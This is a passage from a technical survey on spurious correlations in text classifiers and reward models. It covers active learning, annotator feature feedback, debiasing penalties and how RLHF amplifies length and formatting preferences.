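Even well-chosen examples may have little effect if a project already has a lot of labelled data. In *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Chew and Wang (2026) started with 4,500 labelled examples and added 500 in batches of 100. About 36% of the examples picked by their confidence rule were exceptions to the shortcut, compared with 4% of those picked at random. But if 5% of the original 4,500 were exceptions, adding 500 picked by the rule would raise the overall share to only about 8%. A large network can memorise these few cases and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

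Their method, CAML, therefore keeps each batch separate and uses it to test what the model learns from the earlier data. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model so that adapting to one set of data also improves its results on another. After $n$ rounds, training minimises

$$L_n(\theta) = \ell_0(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{i-1}(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell_0$ is the error on the original data, $\ell_i$ is the error on batch $i$ and $\eta$ is a step size. The expression in brackets is a trial step that improves the fit to everything from earlier rounds. The method then measures the error on the next batch after that step. Strengthening a shortcut would improve the fit to the old data but increase the error on a batch full of exceptions, so training favours features that help with both. The order of the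 batches matters because the model's weaknesses in one round determine which examples the rule picks for the next.

Chew and Wang tested CAML on three image data sets and one text data set, a version of CivilComments that they had altered so that 95% of the toxic comments mention an identity group and 95% of the harmless ones don't. The table shows accuracy on only the exceptions, for the comments and two of the image data sets. The Dominoes data set combines pictures of objects with handwritten digits that predict the label.

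| Data set | Random, ordinary training | Confidence queries, ordinary training | Random, CAML | Confidence queries, CAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes (images) | 25.4% | 40.6% | 29.1% | 53.3% |
| Waterbirds (images) | 43.8% | 49.6% | 57.8% | 65.5% |
| CivilComments (text) | 40.1% | 40.3% | 49.2% | 58.0% |

On the comments, confidence queries did not help with ordinary training. CAML added 9 points even with random batches and almost 18 with queried ones, so both the training method and the choice of examples contributed. The best result, 63.1%, came from a query rule that selects varied examples. Guessing between two labels gives 50%, so the model still handled the exceptions badly.

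Each result averages only three runs, and the experiments compare CAML only with ordinary training on the pooled data. Giving the queried examples extra weight would be a simpler way to prevent dilution and might achieve part of the same gain.

### Exceptions that the model is sure about

Uncertainty sampling works in the linear example because the two features are equally strong. The next table shows the model's score for a positive example at different strengths of the spurious feature. A score near 0 means the model is uncertain, and a negative score means it predicts the wrong label.

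| Class means of the spurious feature | Typical example | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| ±1 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| ±2 | 0.83 | −0.50 |
| ±5 | 0.96 | −0.89 |

When a shortcut is strong enough, the model is almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so the query rule selects neither. Korakakis and colleagues give the example of an NLI model that associates negation with contradiction and confidently labels an entailed hypothesis containing "not" as a contradiction. Active learning then keeps adding examples that do not correct the worst shortcut.

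A sign of this failure is that accuracy rises on ordinary test data but not on a challenge set or data from elsewhere. *Counterfactual Active Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern with entropy queries on film reviews and NLI pairs. Over ten rounds, in-distribution accuracy climbed steadily while out-of-distribution accuracy stayed close to where it started. Confident errors would explain this result, but there could be other causes.

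The simplest remedy is to pick part of each batch at random. Jethava (2019) points out in *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* that random selection finds confident errors. But it takes many labels. In the invented pool, 40 random labels would turn up only two exceptions. Searching where a shortcut is likely to fail takes fewer. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) bases its search on the idea that confident errors caused by biased training data cluster together, so finding one helps to find others. If word counts have already identified "horror" as a suspected shortcut, and 30% of the reviews containing it are favourable, labelling 40 of those reviews at random would yield about 12 exceptions.

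ALVIN, the method that Korakakis and colleagues propose, automates a search of this kind without a list of suspicious words:

1. It looks for likely exceptions among the examples that already have labels. These are the ones that the model gets wrong throughout training, or gets right at one point and wrong later.
2. It pairs each of them with an ordinary example of the same label and computes points between the two in the model's internal representation.
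3. It collects the unlabelled texts closest to these points.
4. From those texts, it selects the ones about which the model is least certain.

With 10% of the pool labelled, ALVIN averaged 69.4% accuracy on out-of-distribution data, compared with 64.9% for plain entropy queries. The method needs some exceptions in the labelled data to start from, which is another reason to begin with a reasonably large random sample.

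### Exceptions that the pool doesn't contain

Active learning can only select examples that are already in the pool, which Tamkin and colleagues list among its limits. If a model treats Spielberg's name as a sign of a positive review, and the pool has no negative reviews of his films, no query rule can find a counterexample. This failure is easy to mistake for success because the model's accuracy looks excellent when every label agrees with the shortcut.

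Labeling a random sample of texts that contain the cue can show whether exceptions are too rare to be worth searching for. If 3% of such texts were exceptions, a random sample of 100 would contain none only about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$). A project that labels 100 and finds no exceptions can therefore be fairly sure that they make up less than 3% of these texts. Further queries would probably find few of them, so it would be better to add text from another source or have people write the missing cases.

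In Deng and colleagues' method, annotators label each example that the query rule selects and then edit it until the label changes. In a small study with tweets, labelling took 54 seconds on average and editing took 48. Editing was much faster than the four or five minutes that Kaushik and colleagues' workers needed, but tweets are short and the annotators had just read them. The paper reports much better out-of-distribution accuracy than existing query methods achieved with the same total number of examples. However, those training experiments used edits from existing data sets, so they don't show how well people edit the examples that a query rule selects.

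### Uncertain examples without a usable answer

A model may also be uncertain because an example is ambiguous or lacks the information needed to answer it. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found an extreme case in visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about images. They tested eight methods for choosing examples to label, with five models on four data sets, and none did consistently better than random selection.

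The active learning methods kept picking questions the models couldn't learn to answer. Some required reading words in the picture or knowing facts not shown in it. Others, such as "what is the person wearing?", had several correct answers. Active learning became more efficient as the researchers removed more of these questions from the pool.

They identified such questions by tracking the model's confidence in the correct answer, which stayed low and hardly changed during training. Automatically removing examples on this basis is risky when the aim is to correct a shortcut, because the examples a model gets wrong throughout training are the ones ALVIN treats as likely exceptions to the shortcut. A hostile Spielberg review and an unanswerable question can look the same in the training record, so a person has to read such examples before deleting them.

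Even answerable examples may get wrong labels if people also find them hard. The practitioners in Romberg and colleagues' survey named hard cases as the biggest obstacle in active learning. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) simulated this problem with three tables of numerical data. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 points on average over the learning curve. Concentrating label errors on difficult examples reduced this advantage more than spreading them evenly did, but only on one data set. On average, uncertainty sampling never did worse than random selection, even when 30% of the labels in the pool were wrong. However, Uy tested a simple classifier on tables, which may be a poor guide to language models.

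In a real project, the warning sign is that annotators disagree much more often on queried texts than on random ones. It is sensible to have two people label each queried text, let them answer "cannot tell", and send disagreements to a third person. Each queried label then costs more, and a comparison with random selection should include that extra cost.

### Data chosen for a model that is later replaced

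The query rule selects training data based on one model's uncertainties, but the data often stay in use after that model is replaced. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested what happens when one model trains on data that another helped to select. They used a linear classifier and two kinds of neural network without BERT's pretraining, on four text classification data sets.

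Active learning beat random selection in 60.9% of the comparisons when the model that selected the data was also trained on them, but in only 37.5% when a different model was trained on them. On customer reviews, for example, one network scored 74.1% with random data and 71.5% with data selected by another network. The results were better for finding names of people, places and organisations in text, where actively selected data usually helped both the model that selected them and the different model trained on them later.

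Examples selected for one pretrained model seem to transfer more easily to another. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) tested whether data selected by active learning for one of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA was useful for training another, using 72 combinations of models, data sets and query rules. The second model did better with this data than with random data in 40 combinations, worse in 17 and about the same in 15. Leaving out the results from the first 500 queried labels changed these counts to 56, 5 and 11.

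The choice of selection rule mattered most early on. Selecting examples by entropy gave worse results than selecting them at random in 11 of 24 combinations, while BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and varied, did worse than random in only two. Entropy tends to pick groups of similar examples, and which groups it picks first depends on the model.

Both studies measured performance on ordinary test data, so they don't show whether protection against a shortcut also carries over from one model to another. It should when both models rely on the same shortcut. But UNMASK found three contradiction patterns that misled BERT and not RoBERTa, so labeling exceptions to them would do little for RoBERTa.

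A team can't detect this problem until it has a successor model to test, so it should record which labels came from random selection and which from queries, and save the unlabelled pool. If the new model does worse when trained on the queried data than on an equally large random sample, the team can run a few more rounds in which the new model chooses the texts. Lowell and colleagues object that a random sample large enough for such comparisons defeats the purpose of active learning. That is a fair objection to labelling thousands of extra texts, but a few hundred random labels are easier to justify because they can also serve as the seed set and reveal errors the model makes with confidence.

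## Asking people which words or reasons matter

Feature feedback is information from people about which words or reasons matter for a label. For example, an annotator who labels a review of a Spielberg film as negative could add in a few seconds that the director's name is irrelevant, which the label alone does not show. People can also highlight the words that justify a label, sort words into genuine and spurious ones, switch off parts of a trained network, or describe a factor missing from the data. Full edits provide much of the same information in more detail, but they take longer. Feature feedback has helped sentiment models handle reviews from new sources, but it has helped little with NLI, where the label depends on how the words of two sentences relate to each other.

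### Highlighting the evidence

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight rationales, which are phrases in a film review that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film. One of the researchers annotated 1,800 reviews, marking eight or nine phrases in each. The instructions let annotators skim plot summaries and told them not to hunt for every relevant phrase.

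The highlights entered training as extra constraints on a linear classifier. For each review, the researchers made several copies and deleted one highlighted phrase from each. If $x$ is the word vector of a positive review, $v$ that of a copy and $w$ the classifier's weights, training aims for

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$$

and accepts violations at a cost. The left side is essentially the total weight of the deleted words, so the constraint gives each highlighted phrase a weight of at least $\mu$. It puts no limit on the weight of "Spielberg", which can fall only because the classifier has less need of it.

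With the largest training sets, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. The 200 test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so this result doesn't show whether the classifier relied less on spurious correlations.

Three of the four timed annotators took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long to label and highlight a review as to only label it. The fourth took 4.5 times as long.

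The annotators agreed only partly on what mattered. Depending on the pair, between 40% and 80% of one person's highlights overlapped with the other's. But 91% of the phrases marked by the annotator who highlighted the least were also marked by someone else. So a highlighted phrase is usually relevant, though an unmarked one may be too. In a few cases, two people read the same phrase in opposite ways. One took "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence for a positive label and the other for a negative one. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) therefore treated highlights as noisy evidence. They assumed that annotators know the right weights but choose highlights partly at random, and inferred the weights from the highlights.

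### Penalising the use of irrelevant words

People can also mark what should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such marks into a penalty on the model's gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Their loss is

$$L = -\sum_n \log p_{n c_n} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

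Here $p_{nk}$ is the model's probability for label $k$ on example $n$, and $c_n$ is the correct label, so the first term is the usual label loss. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone marked input $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $g_{nd}$ is the gradient with respect to that input, $x_{nd}$. The vector $\theta$ contains the model's parameters, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties.

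Take the sentence "Spielberg's film is enjoyable", with a positive label and a mark on "Spielberg". Suppose that a linear classifier has one weight for "enjoyable", another for "Spielberg" ($w_s$) and none for the other words. With two labels, the derivative in the penalty is $w_s(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the positive label. For $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$, the loss is:

| Weights ("enjoyable", "Spielberg") | $p$ | Label loss | Penalty | Total |
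|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |
| (1, 1) | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.580 | 0.707 |
| (0, 2) | 88.1% | 0.127 | 2.320 | 2.447 |

The label loss is the same for all three classifiers, so only the mark distinguishes them. The usual penalty on large weights would favour the wrong classifier, the one with equal weights, because its squared weights sum to 2 and those of the other two sum to 4.

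Deleting "Spielberg" from the vocabulary would also produce the classifier in the top row, but it would permanently remove the word from every text. A mark applies to only one example, and the label loss can outweigh the resulting penalty if other texts show that the word matters. Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty because human marks can be imprecise. Swapping the name for another would require a rule for choosing a suitable replacement, which the penalty doesn't need.

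$\lambda_1$ is usually chosen for the best accuracy on held-out data, but if these data contain the same spurious correlation, this method may select zero. Ross and colleagues instead recommend a value that makes the first two terms roughly equal in size.

The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network scored 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, the network matched the 96% scored by one trained on digits without patches. They had added the patches themselves, so their marks were perfectly accurate. They also used newsgroup posts, but only to compare ways of explaining a model and to generate alternative models automatically, so they did not test human marks on text.

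A gradient is also an imperfect measure of what a model uses. Suppose that in the sentence "Spielberg's film is dull", the name has a weight of 1 and "dull" has a weight of −1. The two cancel, so $p$ is 0.5, and the penalty is zero because it depends on $1-2p$. Without the name, $p$ would be 0.27. The label loss still pushes the weights in the right direction, but the penalty doesn't register the shortcut in the kind of sentence where the shortcut does harm. Marking inputs is also harder with larger models. BERT receives each word as a vector of hundreds of numbers that an annotator can't interpret individually, so a mark has to cover the whole vector.

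### Highlights under distribution shift

By 2021, highlights had a poor reputation because they hardly improved the in-distribution accuracy of models like BERT. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, tested whether they helped on data from other sources. They trained BERT and ELECTRA on 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted, and compared ordinary training with two ways of using the highlights:

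- In joint training, one model learns to predict both the label and the highlighted words.
- In extract-first training, one model learns to pick out words, partly by matching the human highlights, and another predicts the label from those words alone.

The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Model and test set | Labels only | Joint | Extract-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 85.9% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
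| BERT, Amazon | 78.1% | 83.5% | 92.3% |
| BERT, Yelp | 86.8% | 85.7% | 91.6% |
| BERT, Twitter | 70.6% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| ELECTRA, film reviews | 93.2% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| ELECTRA, Amazon | 72.8% | 75.5% | 84.2% |
| ELECTRA, Yelp | 79.0% | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| ELECTRA, Twitter | 67.5% | 72.5% | 66.7% |

Extract-first training produced large gains on Amazon and Yelp reviews but none on Twitter messages. Katakkar and colleagues point out that only 31% of the highlighted words occur in the Twitter data, compared with 78% in the Yelp data. Low overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the Amazon gains were among the largest with an overlap of only 46%.

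Highlighting every review may be unnecessary. With joint training and highlights on a quarter of the reviews, BERT scored 85.3% on Amazon, slightly more than with highlights on all of them. Katakkar and colleagues report that highlighting a quarter of the reviews gave both models gains of about six points on both Amazon and Yelp, but their own figures show no real gain for BERT on Yelp (86.9% against 86.8%). It is also odd that fewer highlights worked better than more, and they suspect that the balance between the two training goals needed more tuning.

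They also repeated the 2007 method with a linear classifier, whose accuracy on Yelp rose from 55.7% to 74.8%. This gain is less impressive than it looks because the starting accuracy was unusually low. Kaushik and colleagues' linear classifier, trained on about 1,700 other film reviews without any highlights, scored 79.9% on Yelp.

The NLI experiment used 6,318 SNLI pairs, each labeled as entailment or contradiction. The scores are F1, which here combines precision and recall over the labels.

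| Model and test set | Labels only | Joint | Extract-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 88.7 | 89.8 | 77.7 |
| BERT, edited premises | 62.9 | 66.6 | 57.9 |
| BERT, MultiNLI | 69.7 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| ELECTRA, SNLI | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| ELECTRA, edited premises | 80.8 | 78.0 | 72.2 |
| ELECTRA, MultiNLI | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

Highlights didn't clearly help BERT, and they made ELECTRA worse. ELECTRA scored 78.9 on MultiNLI with 3,000 highlighted pairs and joint training. Highlights would compare even less favourably for the same annotation time, because if highlighting doubles the time per example, 3,000 highlighted pairs take about as long as 6,000 ordinary ones.

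The likely reason is that single words rarely decide an NLI label. "Amazing" suggests praise in most reviews, but when a premise describes a dog leaping off a boat and a hypothesis describes dogs drinking from a pond, the contradiction depends on both "leaping" and "drinking". Annotators had also highlighted 80% of the NLI vocabulary at least once, compared with 21% of the review vocabulary, so the highlights did little to narrow down the relevant words.

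Highlights can even strengthen a shortcut. Katakkar and colleagues measured word overlap as the number of words the two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Overlap averaged 0.25 for entailed pairs and 0.16 for contradictions when they counted all words, and 0.30 and 0.09 when they counted only highlighted words. Because the gap is wider among highlighted words, a model that concentrates on them may rely more on overlap as a sign of entailment, the shortcut that HANS was built to detect.

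The failure may still lie partly in the training methods. Katakkar and colleagues note that Stacey and colleagues reported gains on both SNLI and MultiNLI when they used human explanations to guide a model's attention. Nobody has explained why the results differ.

### Replacing the words that nobody marked

Highlights can also be used to create new training examples. If the highlighted words determine the label, a program can change the other words and keep the label. In *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried this with only 50 IMDb reviews. Annotators highlighted phrases of up to three words, and RoBERTa replaced 5% of the remaining words with others that fitted the context. Seven altered copies of each review, together with the originals, gave 400 training examples.

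In an optional correction stage, people checked the phrases that most influenced the trained model. If the model relied on an irrelevant phrase, such as the film title "Soylent Green", the program replaced it in new copies. If the model had overlooked a relevant phrase, the sentence containing it became a new training example. This stage started from 100 reviews. All the models in the table are RoBERTa.

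| Training data | IMDb | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.6% | 77.3% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| 50 reviews, 350 copies with any words replaced | 89.7% | 79.2% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| 50 reviews, 350 copies with unmarked words replaced | 90.2% | 80.5% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| 100 reviews, 700 copies from the correction stage | 90.8% | 80.3% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| 1,707 reviews | 93.2% | 71.2% | 93.7% | 90.3% |
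| 1,707 reviews and human edits | 92.7% | 70.0% | 91.9% | 90.5% |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that 100 highlighted reviews did better on the other sources than 1,707 reviews with full edits. But 50 ordinary reviews did about as well as the edited set on Yelp and Amazon, and better on Twitter, so RoBERTa's pretraining seems to account for most of this result. In the table, replacing unmarked words did only 0.4 to 1.3 points better than replacing any words. This difference is what the highlights contribute, and it is small compared with the variation between runs.

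The paper also calculates that its approach is about 28 times more efficient than full edits. Most of the difference comes from comparing 100 highlighted reviews with 1,707 edited ones. Highlighting a review took 184 seconds and editing one took 300, so highlighting was 1.6 times as fast. The experiment didn't include a model trained on edits of only 100 reviews, which would have been the fairer comparison.

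### Sorting words and switching off features

People can judge a trained model's features directly instead of reading reviews one by one. Wang and Culotta listed the words with the largest weights in their sentence classifiers and had people mark the spurious ones. For film reviews, 90 of the 264 words were spurious. To extend these judgements to other words, they trained a second classifier to label words as genuine or spurious. It compares each sentence containing a word with that sentence's closest match. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" closely matches "it's rare to see a movie that", but the two sentences have different labels, which suggests that "refreshing" is genuine. Replacing "spielberg" with "kevin" usually leaves the label unchanged, so "spielberg" is probably spurious.

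Given one spurious and one genuine word, this classifier ranks the spurious word as more suspicious 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the data set, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on words from Kindle reviews did nearly as well on film reviews (74%) as one trained on film-review words (78%), so one round of sorting can be used for several projects.

Removing the suspicious words improved results on sentences where a spurious word was misleading, by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. On sentences where the spurious words pointed to the right label, results fell by about 20 points. There were more of these sentences, so the overall score also fell. The linear model in the first section predicts this decline when a classifier stops using a shortcut while the spurious correlation still holds.

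Neural networks don't have a weight for each word, but people can inspect the features that a network has learned. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, used small networks that turn a text into 30 numbers and predict the label from those. Their procedure had four steps:

1. For each of the 30 features, a program collects the phrases that activate it most and displays them as a word cloud.
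2. Ten crowd workers choose the label that the word cloud suggests, or answer that it could be either.
3. If the majority doesn't choose the label that the network associates with the feature, the researchers disconnect the feature from the output.
4. They retrain only the final layer, so that the remaining features can take over.

One network, trained to distinguish Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, had learned to treat the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider, as signs of atheism. Workers voted to switch off about 14 of its 30 features. The F1 score then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious and atheist websites.

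The results were mixed when the shortcut was gender. The workers' votes reduced the differences in error rates between men and women in a task that separates surgeons' biographies from nurses', but they made gender bias worse in abusive language detection. Some of the network's features combined gender words with relevant ones, responding to phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", and most workers reasonably judged these features relevant. When one annotator switched off every feature that involved gender words, bias in abuse detection generally fell, but the F1 score also fell by four points on the original data.

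That problem is worse for larger models. BERT-base has 768 such features rather than 30, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that people judge larger components of the model instead.

### Features that are partly genuine

All these methods ask whether a feature matters, but sometimes the better question is how much. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of a film review that includes the rating "8/10". In an ambiguous review the rating is useful evidence, but a model may follow it even when the rest of the text is clearly hostile. Their method, FEAG, estimates how much a feature changes the correct label when everything else stays the same, and trains the model to give the feature the same influence. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty to the label loss:

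$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(X^j,1) - f(X^j,0) - \tau^j\big)^2$$

Here $f(X^j,1)$ is the model's output with feature $j$ present, $f(X^j,0)$ is its output with the feature absent, and $\tau^j$ is the estimated effect. The estimated effect of a high rating was about 0.53, compared with 0.72 from a BERT model trained in the ordinary way. Suppose a model gives a review a 95% chance of being positive with the high rating and 20% without it. The difference is 0.75, so the penalty before weighting is $(0.75-0.53)^2 \approx 0.05$. If $\tau^j$ were zero, as it would be for a wholly spurious feature, the penalty would be 0.56.

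In the experiments, Bansal and Sharma used a version that is easier to train. It adds copies of the reviews with the feature switched on or off and changes some of their labels, more when the estimated effect is larger. They compared it with removing the ratings and with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group of examples the model handles worst. The four groups are defined by whether the label is positive or negative and whether the review has a high rating.

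| Method | All reviews | Average of the four groups | Negative reviews with a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 56.3% | 5.8% |
| Ratings removed | 78.7% | 76.8% | 79.4% |
| GroupDRO | 82.3% | 73.4% | 55.6% |
| FEAG, estimated effect | 89.4% | 63.4% | 15.3% |
| FEAG, effect set to zero | 89.3% | 68.0% | 33.3% |

FEAG improved the group average without lowering overall accuracy, but the model still got most of the exceptions wrong. Setting the effect to zero worked better than using the estimate, which gives little support to the argument for partial effects. But on toxic comments with the word "kill", using the estimate worked slightly better on both averages.

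IMDb's labels come from star ratings, so a reviewer who writes "8/10" has practically stated the label. A model meant to predict star ratings should use that score, but it is a spurious cue for a model meant to judge the opinion expressed in the prose. Lu and colleagues told their annotators never to highlight numerical ratings, because other sites use different scales.

An effect estimated from labels can also reproduce the annotators' prejudices. In the toxicity data, the estimated effect of "gay" was 22 points, compared with 15 for "racist". Bansal and Sharma suggest that the figure for "gay" may reflect annotator bias. A model trained to match it would keep that bias, so someone still has to decide which effects are legitimate and set the others to zero.

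### Describing what the data leave out

Sometimes the relevant factor isn't in the text or other inputs, so nobody can highlight it. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, showed training examples and their labels to crowd workers and asked what else could explain each label. They converted the answers into vectors, so that examples with similar inputs and similar explanations were close together. Training then minimised the loss on whichever sufficiently large group of such examples had the highest loss, rather than the average loss over all examples.

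Suppose that 10% of the examples share a hidden factor. One model has an average loss of 2.0 on these examples and 0.1 on the rest, while another has 0.8 and 0.3. Ordinary training minimizes overall loss, so it would select the first model (0.29 against 0.35), whereas worst-case training minimizes loss on the worst group, so it would select the second (0.8 against 2.0). Without the explanations, the worst group could be any collection of misclassified examples, including ones that no model could classify correctly.

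The two experiments with human answers tested a simple classifier on tasks other than text classification. In one, it learned to read digits from images, 10% of which were upside down, and was tested only on upside-down images. In the other, it predicted from officers' reports whether a police stop in New York had led to an arrest. Most of the training stops were in Manhattan, and all the test stops were in Brooklyn.

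| Training | Upside-down digits | Police stops in Brooklyn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43% | 60.5% |
| Worst-case, with workers' explanations | 48% | 62% |

Shuffling the explanations among the examples removed the gain in both experiments, so the gain depended on their content. Accuracy on the digits reached 52% when the true transformations replaced the workers' answers. But the workers' task was easy, because the researchers asked them what transformation had been applied to the image, which revealed the kind of factor to look for.

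The police experiment had no such hint, and its evidence is weaker. The explanations helped predict where a stop took place, raising accuracy from 61.3% to 64.8%, but adding the arrest label instead raised it to 65.9%. The workers had seen that label, so their answers may have contained little information about location beyond it.

### Written reasons and large language models

Large language models can learn from full written explanations, which can state a relation between two sentences that highlighted words can't express. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) trains a smaller "student" model on both correct and faulty explanations. The student learns to give the answer when the explanation is correct and to write a corrected version when it is faulty. This is meant to keep it from jumping to an answer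 based on superficial features of the question. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) examines more generally how training on explanations affects a model's performance and reliability.

This resembles the correction stage that Lu and colleagues used, but doesn't require a person to say which features are irrelevant. An explanation, like a highlight, can be correct even if the model used something else to reach its answer. To show that human explanations remove a shortcut, a study would have to compare them with ordinary labels of equal cost on examples where the shortcut fails.

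## Training on human preferences

A question such as "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" has many good answers, so people compare answers instead of labelling them. A reward model learns from these comparisons, and its scores then guide the training of a language model. But people also tend to choose longer and tidier answers, and training the language model on the reward model's scores can make a slight tendency much stronger.

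### From comparisons to scores

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score $r$. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores of two answers to the same prompt into the probability that people prefer the first:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that people choose A is 73%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$, averaged over all comparisons. For this pair, the loss is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

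Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt has no effect. This rules out shortcuts based on the prompt alone. The word "horror" could predict the label of a film review because some genres get worse reviews than others, but the topic of a prompt can't predict which of two answers to it will win. Differences between the answers can still predict the winner, and many of these differences are irrelevant to quality.

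In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the language model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same model before this stage. The KL term measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The two stages together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

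### How training exaggerates a habit

If the longer answer wins 70% of the comparisons, a reward model that only counts words is right 70% of the time. That accuracy would not look suspicious. A standard reward model in Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, predicted 70.6% of the held-out choices in a set of dialogue comparisons.

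Suppose also that the language model writes a long and a short answer equally often, and that the two are equally good. The word counter fits the data best if it gives the long answer a reward $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher than the short one. The training objective has an exact solution, $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, so training multiplies the odds of a long answer by $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$.

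| $\beta$ | Long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

At $\beta = 1$ the language model reproduces the annotators' habit, and at lower values it exaggerates that habit. A real model also isn't limited to two lengths, so if the score keeps rising with the number of words, the model can learn to write longer answers than any the annotators compared.

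The real imbalance is smaller. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier findings that people chose the longer answer in 56–63% of comparisons in open data sets, and that reward models learned a strong link between length and score from this. Some of the imbalance is legitimate. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that annotators are instructed to choose the more informative answer, which is usually longer.

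### Why more comparisons don't help

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed a linear model trained on comparisons. Let $\Delta_q$ be the winner's lead over the loser in quality and $\Delta_s$ its lead in length. As long as the differences in score stay small, the weights on quality and length approximately solve

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_q^2]\,w_q + \mathbb{E}[\Delta_q\Delta_s]\,w_s = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_q], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta_q\Delta_s]\,w_q + \mathbb{E}[\Delta_s^2]\,w_s = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_s]$$

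Suppose both mean squares are 1, the mean product is 0.5 (better answers tend to be longer), and the winner's average lead in quality is 0.2. If its average lead in length is 0.15, the weights are 0.33 on quality and 0.13 on length. As in the earlier linear example, more data of the same kind would not change these weights.

According to the paper, length generally gets some weight if it either predicts the winner or correlates with quality. An important exception is when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and depend only on quality. In that case, the average lead in length in this example is 0.1, and the solution gives quality a weight of 0.4 and length a weight of exactly 0. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work, says that the problem arises even if the choices match true quality perfectly, but this exception shows that it doesn't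 always. The exception also requires a model that measures quality without error, much like the earlier analysis in which the text determines the label, so it offers little reassurance in practice.

### Evidence on length, formatting and agreement

Formatting is one case where it is hard to say what counts as a bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When a language model rewrote answers as lists, the reward models tested preferred the list 89.5% of the time. People who saw the rewritten pairs favoured lists about as often as the reward models did, so the gap between the two figures does not by itself show that the models exaggerate human preferences.

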